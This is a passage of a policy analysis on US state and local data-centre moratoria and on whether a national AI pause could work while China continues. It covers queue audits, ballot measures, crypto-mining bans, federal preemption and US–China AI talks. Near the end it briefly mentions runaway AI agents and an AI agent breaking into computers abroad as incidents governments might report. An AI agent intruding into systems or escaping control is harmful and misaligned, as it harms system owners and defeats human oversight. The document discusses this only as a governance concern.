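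Texas matters far more to the industry. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited every project in the queue. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, and that about 90 percent of the requests came from data centres. Abbott complained that some owners had not completed a legally required survey of their water and power use, which was part of a state spending law. The grid operator, ERCOT, said in August that it aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

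Abbott then lost his seat to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who has promised an immediate statewide moratorium. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, has also paused data centre permits. Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) describes how the small city of Umatilla, which has about a fifth of the state's data centre sector, declared a state of emergency in October over the tax revenue it might lose and threatened to sue.

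More states may act in 2027. In New Mexico, Democrats are drafting a moratorium that might last 18 months, and Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to order a pause on her first day in office. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that writing the permanent rules could take 18 to 24 months, so an 18-month moratorium could expire before they were ready. The state is home to Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. Some of the politicians who helped bring the project there now support a pause, so the moratorium's original sponsors worry that these politicians will weaken the permanent rules.

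Colorado legislator Junie Joseph is drafting a moratorium on the largest data centres. Governor-elect Phil Weiser wants regulation but also sees data centres as a source of jobs in towns that are losing coal plants. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that at least 18 Colorado cities and towns already have moratoria. The number of data centres in the state has still risen from 56 to 65 since the legislature's 2026 session ended.

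### Cities and ballot measures

La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports that Californian communities passed or proposed at least 26 moratoria, bans or similar resolutions between June and October. City moratoria are usually short. Oakland's lasts 45 days, and Denton's, in Texas, lasts 90. A city council normally uses a pause of this length to write zoning rules, which may then restrict data centres for much longer.

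On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ballotpedia counted at least 50 measures in the whole of 2026, and voters had chosen limits in 46 of the 47 decided by November 4 (Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*). The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

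Many of these measures are caps, typically 25 megawatts in the Midwest. Other communities voted for temporary pauses or for the right to approve each project. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard went further and banned data centres, with 76 and 77 percent of the vote (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

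Opposition was strong in the places that voted, but fewer than 270,000 people took part, by More Perfect Union's count. State law often protects projects that already have permits. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect a moratorium to reduce competition for existing data centres and raise the rents they charge. A moratorium can therefore help the largest AI companies, which already have data centres, and hurt smaller rivals that need to build or rent one.

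### Why people object

Hochul said progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill, deleted water supply, or noise pollution". Most supporters of these measures say something similar. Denton's council cited utility costs, the environment and grid reliability, and Joseph says her concern in Colorado "is not about the technology itself".

The evidence on electricity prices is mixed. In May the Congressional Research Service found little evidence that data centres were affecting rates nationwide, according to East Idaho News' *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s Congress under siege* (2026). A later Cornell University study of four major power grids found that data centres had raised wholesale prices, most where the grid was already stretched. Both findings can be true, since a large increase near a cluster of data centres may barely change a national average. The Cornell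 study also found that poorer rural households bore much of the cost, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

Worries about AI contribute to the opposition to data centres. The CBS exit poll found that most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good, and these voters opposed having a data centre in their community. But few local measures depend on what a data centre will compute, so a data centre that resolved every complaint about power, water and noise could train models just as fast.

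### How much construction has stopped

Estimates of the projects lost to local opposition differ widely.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2026, to September 30 | At least $260 billion | Projects cancelled after sustained local opposition |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | About $130 billion | The same |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | $68 billion | 45 projects that opponents blocked or delayed |
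| McLaren | July to September | $64 billion | Planned investments halted |

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the largest figures. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter count, and McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives a third-quarter total half as large as Heatmap's. The two totals may differ because they use different definitions of a lost project, or because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) adds that Heatmap's total omits some projects stalled by the state pauses in Texas and New York.

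The cancelled projects are worth almost a third of the more than $800 billion that the big technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI this year, but that ratio doesn't measure how much of the industry's growth opponents have stopped. A project's value usually covers several years of construction and equipment, and some of the projects might have failed anyway for lack of power, customers or money. In September, a developer withdrew a $580 million data centre from Prosper, Texas, after a town commission voted 7 to 0 against it. Heatmap would reasonably count that as a loss to local opposition, but the company can still apply elsewhere.

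Developers often apply for grid connections in several places for a project they intend to build once. A 2025 Texas law makes them disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, which suggests that legislators knew about this. All data centres in the United States used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, or roughly 20 gigawatts on average. The Texas queue alone contains more than 20 times that much data centre demand. Most of it was never going to be built, so a pause on the whole queue delays much less real capacity than the queue's total.

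Cancellation counts can also be too low. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that governments increasingly restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one. A company that avoids a county with such restrictions never files an application there, so there is no project to cancel.

### What happened when governments stopped cryptocurrency mines

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve guessing puzzles to win new coins. Mining uses huge amounts of electricity and can happen almost anywhere, so past restrictions on it give some idea of how computing moves in response.

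In November 2022 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a two-year moratorium on some new cryptocurrency mines, the first statewide law of its kind. It stopped the state from issuing new air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that supplied mines directly, which made it narrower than the ban on new large-scale operations described in WXXI News' *Hochul signs temporary cryptocurrency-mining moratorium* (2022). A gas-fired plant on Seneca Lake that had inspired much of the opposition kept mining because it had applied to renew its permit before the law took effect. The moratorium expired in November 2024. It may have kept some old power plants from reopening, but miners didn't need to leave the state because they could still buy power from the grid.

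China's ban was an executive measure and went much further. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and provincial governments closed mines within weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used internet addresses recorded by mining pools to estimate that China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing power fell from 46 percent in April to zero in July. The American share rose from about 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August.

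Much of that rise came from the loss of China's 46 percent, not from machines moving to the United States. Even if nobody else had added a machine, the American share would have risen to 31 percent. The worldwide total, which is better evidence, fell by about half between May and early July and recovered by around the end of the year, as miners shipped their machines abroad and others bought new ones. A ban on nearly half of the world's mining therefore reduced the total for about six months.

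In September 2021 China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining jumped back to 22 percent. The Cambridge researchers thought it unlikely that so many mines could have reopened within a month, and concluded that some miners had probably stayed in China and hidden their locations. Miners can spread their machines among small buildings and disguise their internet traffic, but a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is harder to hide because it has its own substation.

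AI data centres are also harder to move than cryptocurrency mines. A miner can pack its machines into shipping containers and restart them wherever it finds cheap power and a basic internet connection. An AI company needs a purpose-built site, fast connections between its chips, and often hundreds of megawatts in one place. A comparable ban on AI data centres would probably cause a longer interruption, especially if it closed existing sites, as China's ban on mining did. But the American moratoria stop only new building, and a developer can change location more easily before buying its equipment than after installing it.

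Developers have begun looking for other sites. After the Texas pause, lawyers told developers in a hurry to consider starting up without an ERCOT connection (Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026)). That mostly means building a power plant on site, which may cost more and pollute more. Tech:NYC, which lobbied against New York's pause and whose members include Google and Meta, warned that the pause would encourage companies to invest elsewhere. That prediction is plausible for a measure that covers only one state.

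### Whether federal law could override the moratoria

No federal statute prevents a state from pausing data centres, and land use is traditionally a state and local responsibility. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws is not a statute and does not change this. It told officials drafting a proposal for Congress not to override state rules on data centre infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. A state that justifies a pause by citing electricity costs could also rely on the 1983 reactor ruling.

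Companies could argue that a moratorium interferes with commerce between states. They would have a strong case if a state blocked out-of-state firms while letting local ones build. A court would usually uphold a moratorium that treats all developers alike, unless the burden on commerce clearly outweighed the local benefits.

Congress could override the states because data centres serve customers across the country. It has done so for other infrastructure. A company with a federal certificate for an interstate gas pipeline can take land over local objections. Under a 1996 telecommunications law, towns can decide where mobile phone masts go but cannot shut out phone service. Congress could write a similar rule for data centres, or create a federal permit to replace the state ones. It could not order state officials to issue permits, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not make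 states carry out federal programmes.

The new Congress is unlikely to do any of this. The House has overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the electricity costs they cause (News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026)), but that would add to state regulation rather than override it. The administration also has weaker tools, such as the proposal in its 2025 AI plan to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI rules. Extending that proposal to states with data centre moratoria would probably start a dispute with Congress and the courts over who controls the money.

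Building on federal land is a more direct way to avoid local opposition. In Boulder City, Nevada, the planning commission recommended in May that the city reject a data centre on city-owned land. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management allowed the same developer to put one on nearby federal land, in place of a solar farm, without a new environmental review (KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026)). An appeals board halted the approval in September, and the bureau has been reviewing it again since October. In November nearly 71 percent of the city's voters opposed data centres on a large area of city land, but their vote does not bind the federal government.

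Developers have proposed at least 17 data centre campuses on federal land in six western states, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*. As of September, none had been built. Some state rules still apply to private developers on federal land. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a state could require a mining company in a national forest to get an environmental permit, although the justices assumed that the state could not dictate land use there. A halt to environmental permits, like New York's, might therefore apply on federal land where a zoning ban would not. Several Democrats want to ban data centres on federal land, and ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* reports that two critics of the administration's plans are in line to lead the natural resources committees in January.

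States can also override their own towns. In the past two years, at least nine states have considered bills to limit local control over data centres or AI, and West Virginia has passed one, according to Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block*. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that most states are unlikely to follow because data centres are so unpopular. The November results support that view, at least for the next few years.

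### What would show that AI had slowed

A list of cancelled projects cannot show whether AI has slowed, because it leaves out what the developers did next. To find out, researchers would have to follow each project for several years and record whether the developer or its intended customer opened an equivalent site elsewhere, and how much later.

Suppose towns reject ten projects of 500 megawatts each, and eight of them open in other states a year late. The country has 5 gigawatts less than planned in the first year but only 1 gigawatt less after that. A count of cancellations would show a loss of 5 gigawatts in both periods. The quarterly reports that S. 4214 would require would help to distinguish delayed capacity from lost capacity, and Congress could require them without passing the rest of the bill.

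If developers began proposing many data centres of 24 or 49 megawatts, just under the usual limits, the rules would be changing the size of each data centre but perhaps not the total capacity. It will be hard to separate the effect of these measures from other causes by comparing towns that narrowly passed one with towns that narrowly rejected one, because voters passed most of them by wide margins and only one town voted no.

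Rental prices for AI chips would be a more direct sign of a shortage. If moratoria were causing one, prices should rise, especially in regions with the strictest rules. Fast-growing demand would raise prices too, so researchers would also need to know whether finished chips were sitting in warehouses because no data centre had the space and power to run them. That would be strong evidence that a lack of data centres was holding the industry back. If buyers sent the chips to data centres abroad instead, the moratoria would have moved the work there.

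Even a proven shortage of computing power might not slow development of the most advanced models. A company could protect its largest training runs by raising prices, limiting free use or cancelling less important products. Customers, start-ups and academic researchers would then be affected first. To show that frontier development had slowed, researchers would need to find that the largest training runs were growing more slowly than before, and that new models were improving more slowly on the same tests. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as a fall in investment or a voluntary safety pause.

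## What a national ban achieves when other countries continue

If other countries continue at full speed, a national ban on advanced AI delays the world's most capable systems by about as long as the banning country's lead over them. For the United States, that is probably months rather than years. The delay would be longer if Chinese progress depends heavily on American chips and models, and longer still if China stopped too. The United States and China have begun to discuss AI accidents, but neither has proposed a joint limit on development.

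### Why a rival might overtake, and why it might slow down

Castro objected to the Sanders–Casar bill on the grounds that China would not stop just because the United States did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, says American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country that paused for a year might have to defend its computers against attackers who had newer AI.

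A permanent ban could also be very expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give about even odds that AI will automate most work by the end of the century and push world economic growth above 30 percent a year. If one country's economy grew at 30 percent a year and another's at 3 percent, the first would grow tenfold relative to the second in about ten years. They accept that regulation could prevent such growth, but think that preventing it would generally require lasting global coordination, which may be infeasible as training gets cheaper. This is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a pause of a year or two.

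Supporters of a ban can reply that a follower's speed depends partly on the leader. Chinese companies read American research and use American-designed chips, and Bessent thinks China's effort to build its own chips is "probably many years behind". In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers could still learn from the existing ones, but they would have to find the next improvements themselves.

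The argument that an American ban would also slow other countries is strongest for chips, but only if export controls hold. American companies that stopped training would need fewer new chips, and Nvidia would look for other buyers. The export clause in S. 4214 is meant to prevent those sales. The argument is weaker for research, because Chinese developers publish a lot of their own work and American companies learn from it too. A ban might also persuade some researchers to leave the United States.

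### Britain's machines and mechanics

Britain once led the world in textile machinery and tried to stop other countries from copying it. From 1718 Parliament punished people who recruited certain skilled workers to go abroad, and in 1750 it raised the penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each worker recruited. Between 1774 and the mid-1780s it banned the export of most textile machinery, along with models and plans of it.

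Smugglers shipped machines in pieces or hid them among other goods. Customs officers could seize any they found, but could do little about what a mechanic remembered. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in a leading Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 without revealing his trade. By the end of 1790 he had built working copies of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines in Rhode Island. His backers had already bought locally made machines, but had no one who could get them to work properly. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800, and his family's company became one of Europe's largest machine makers.

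Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824, then allowed licensed exports of some machines, and in 1843 repealed the remaining ban. British machine makers had argued that foreigners who couldn't buy their products were learning to build their own. Many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the ban because foreign mills competed with them. The American argument over chip exports is similarly divided. Nvidia wants the sales, and Bessent reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of its H200 chips "as they try to build out their own chip stack".

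The British laws may still have delayed the spread of the machines. Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, about 19 years before Slater's machines ran in America. War, distance and America's small market also caused some of that delay, so nobody can say how much the laws added. The case is only a partial guide to an AI ban, because Britain kept using and improving its machines. It shows that a leading country can slow its followers for a time but struggles to stop people from taking their knowledge elsewhere, and an engineer today can send a training method abroad in seconds.

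Military secrecy did not work much better. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies undermined the security of the American atomic bomb project, and he concludes that even with similar security, rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader. A country that planned to use its lead for a long pause would therefore have to protect its research much better than the bomb project did.

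### How far ahead the United States is

Trump claimed in September that the United States led China in AI by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but he gave no measurement. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months and warned against drawing wider conclusions from that figure.

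The warning matters because a country can be close behind in one field and much further behind in another. Tests of finished models are also weak evidence of who has more chips, which affects how fast each country can move next. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, but this is not the gap between countries, even though many of the best open models are Chinese.

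In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A small gap makes both sides reluctant to stop, because American officials fear losing the lead during a pause and Chinese officials have a reason to keep going until they catch up.

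### What a twelve-month pause would cost

The effect of a pause on the lead depends mainly on the size of the lead, the length of the pause and the rival's speed during it. If progress is measured in months at the normal pace:

lead after the pause = lead before − (length of pause × rival's pace)

With a six-month lead and a twelve-month pause, the United States would end six months behind if China kept its previous pace (a pace of 1), since 6 − (12 × 1) = −6. If China slowed to half that pace (0.5), the two countries would finish level. The table gives the American position after a twelve-month pause under other assumptions.

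| American lead before the pause | China keeps its pace | China's pace halves | China's pace falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months behind | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| 6 months | 6 months behind | Level | 3 months ahead |
| 7 months | 5 months behind | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 12 months | Level | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead |

If Trump's estimate of the American lead is right, a one-year pause would at worst leave the United States level with China. If the British institute's estimate for cyber tasks applied to AI as a whole, the United States would fall behind unless China slowed by about half. The institute warns against generalizing its estimate in this way.

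A shorter pause or a slowdown would set the United States back less. If it had a six-month lead and China continued at full pace, it could stop for three months and still be three months ahead, or work at half speed for a year and end up level with China. Under a permanent ban, the lead would eventually disappear however slowly China moved. Even at a tenth of its normal pace, China would close a six-month gap in five years.

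A national ban's effect on safety depends on how much it delays the first dangerous system built anywhere. Suppose that American companies are nine months from building one and China is six months behind them. Without a pause, the first dangerous system appears in month 9. If the United States stops for twelve months, its companies get there in month 21, but China gets there in month 15 if it keeps its pace. The pause then delays the danger by six months, and a permanent American ban would not delay it any longer. If China's pace halves during the pause, both countries get there in month 21, and the delay is the full twelve months.

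Those months would be worth having only if people used them well. Researchers could study how to control current models, and the two governments could try to negotiate. But if China built the dangerous system first, the American research would help only if Chinese developers adopted it.

This model leaves out a lot:

- It assumes that overtaking is as easy as following. A follower knows which goals are achievable and can copy methods that work, so China might slow down once it drew level. The model may therefore overstate how far behind the United States would fall.
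- It assumes a steady pace. If AI increasingly does the work of AI research, a company that gets slightly ahead could move further ahead, and a small loss during a pause could become a large one.
- American researchers could keep improving their methods in small experiments during the pause and use them all at once afterwards.
- Other countries might also build advanced AI, and either side could break the rules in secret.

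### A ban that depended on the Soviet Union

Congress has dealt with a similar problem by making a restriction depend on a rival's actions. In September 1985 an American fighter jet launched a missile that destroyed an ageing US research satellite. That December Congress barred spending on further tests of the weapon against an object in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had tested a dedicated anti-satellite weapon against one since early October.

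The Soviets had already stopped testing their own weapon, a satellite that approached its target and exploded. Their last test was in June 1982, and in August 1983 their leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to launch anti-satellite weapons as long as other countries also refrained. The Soviets kept their weapon in service but did not resume testing after the American test, so Reagan, who opposed the ban, had no Soviet test to certify.

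Congress renewed the restriction for the next two years. The Air Force still launched the missile twice in 1986, but aimed it at stars, which let engineers check its heat-seeking sensor without hitting a target. By then the programme's estimated cost had also risen steeply. The administration cancelled the programme in early 1988, so the ban contributed to the weapon's end but was not the only cause.

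The American military had the ability to destroy satellites again by 2008, when a Navy ship destroyed a failing US satellite with a missile designed to intercept other missiles. China had destroyed one of its own satellites a year earlier. The 1985 condition referred only to the Soviet Union, so a Chinese test would not have lifted the ban. The 1992 nuclear testing law referred to any foreign state, so India's test in 1998 was enough to end its ban. An AI law would also have to specify which countries' actions could lift its ban. A condition covering only China would keep the ban in place even if a third country moved ahead, but with a condition covering every country, one company in a small country could end the American ban.

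The anti-satellite condition worked partly because tests in orbit are hard to hide. American radar tracked satellites and debris, so neither senators nor the president could easily misstate what had happened. American officials could observe much less of a Chinese AI training run.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the two governments' first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that he wanted shared procedures for dealing with runaway AI agents and with dangerous groups that no government controls. He also said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong news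 report. He left the responsibility for slowing down to the companies and did not propose that the two governments require it.

Days later, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to hold a continuing dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to artificial intelligence. A joint statement on "super intelligence" in Trump's sense would therefore not be about the systems Sanders wants to prohibit.

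The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country as a likely reason for notification. Without such a channel, a government could mistake an accident like the Hugging Face break-in for a deliberate attack.

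Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement also covers only the use of AI, so both countries could fully comply and still build AI as fast as they can.

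The governments set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published a result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

China's public position is more favourable to international rules than Washington's. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. These statements are compatible with a limit on training but don't commit China to one.

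In Shenzhen Trump again rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said of AI that "we have to be careful". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold talks. But Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The record since September supports him, because the two governments have so far agreed only to share information and keep humans involved in military decisions.

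### Acting alone, on a condition or after a treaty

A national ban can apply whatever rivals do, lapse if they continue, or wait until they have agreed to stop.

| Form of ban | What starts it | What ends it | If China keeps developing advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | An act of Congress | Repeal, or a release condition at home | China closes the gap and may overtake |
| Conditional on rivals | An act of Congress | A rival crosses a stated line and a US official confirms it | American companies resume, perhaps some months late |
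| After a treaty | A treaty and a US law to apply it | Withdrawal from the treaty, or a serious breach | No treaty, so no ban |

Congress could pass a unilateral ban sooner than any other kind, because it needs no other country's agreement. Such a ban might also make negotiation easier by showing that the United States was willing to make a sacrifice. But China would have less reason to offer anything in return once the United States had stopped. The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill is unilateral, and the conditions for lifting it concern the new American department rather than anything China does.

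A conditional ban addresses continued development abroad by threatening to let American companies resume if a specified event occurs. It is difficult to choose an event that Americans can detect in time. Congress could choose the release of a Chinese model above some level of ability, because outsiders can test a released model. But suppose a Chinese company uses such a model privately for three months before releasing it, and American officials then take two months to test it and certify the result. American companies would restart five months after the Chinese model was finished, which could use up most of a lead of four to seven months. Congress could reduce the loss by setting the threshold well below the abilities it most feared, or by letting companies prepare a training run during the ban but not start it.

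Congress would also have to decide who certifies that the event ending the ban has happened. A president who disliked the ban could end it on weak evidence, which was much harder when the event was a satellite test. Requiring the intelligence agencies to publish their reasons would help, although some of their evidence would be secret. Congress could also reverse the condition, so that American limits took effect only after China had adopted matching ones. If China refused, the United States would lose nothing, but the law would not slow anyone down.

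A ban that follows a treaty avoids giving other countries the lead, but it is the hardest kind to obtain. Congress can't negotiate a treaty itself, and two-thirds of the senators voting must approve one, the same share needed to override a veto. Congress could prepare by passing a law that would take effect once a treaty did, but the law would still depend on a president who rejects international rules negotiating that treaty.

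The early history of nuclear weapons suggests why China might refuse even an offer that sounds fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. One of the studies Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to the same study, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

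A joint halt to AI today would similarly leave the United States ahead. American negotiators could offer something in exchange, such as access to AI services or a share of the economic gains. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also covers, combines national regulation and widely shared benefits with joint limits on supplying chips to countries that stay out. China might still prefer to catch up before agreeing to a halt. A treaty could then become easier to negotiate while the technology became more dangerous.

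Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres. In principle, a country that had stopped could make the same threat against one that continued. But a mistaken attack could start a war, and the threat would do little to stop a project that nobody had found.

### What would settle which ban is feasible

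The case for a unilateral pause depends on how fast China could move without new American technology. Researchers could partly test this by comparing Chinese and American progress before and after the November rule on renting chips abroad, using tests that no developer has seen. If Chinese progress slowed while American progress did not, that would be some evidence that access to chips limits how fast China can move. To measure how much Chinese developers rely on the outputs of American models, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with answers from American systems and one without, and see how much longer the second took to reach the same scores.

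A conditional ban needs a reliable way to detect large training runs in other countries. American intelligence analysts could practise on American data centres, using only the kinds of evidence they can get about Chinese ones, such as satellite images and estimates of power use. They would identify which sites had carried out a large training run and when, and the owners would then tell them whether they were right. If the analysts could not find such runs in the United States, a president could not confidently certify that one had taken place in China.

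The most useful evidence for a treaty would be small agreements that require each side to give something up. The two governments could exchange lists of their largest data centres, or each let the other's inspectors visit one site. A government that will not tell its rival about an accident is unlikely to let the rival's inspectors check its training runs, so a channel for reporting incidents between the two governments matters too. Congress can help with that channel by requiring American companies to report serious incidents, which Triolo considers a precondition.
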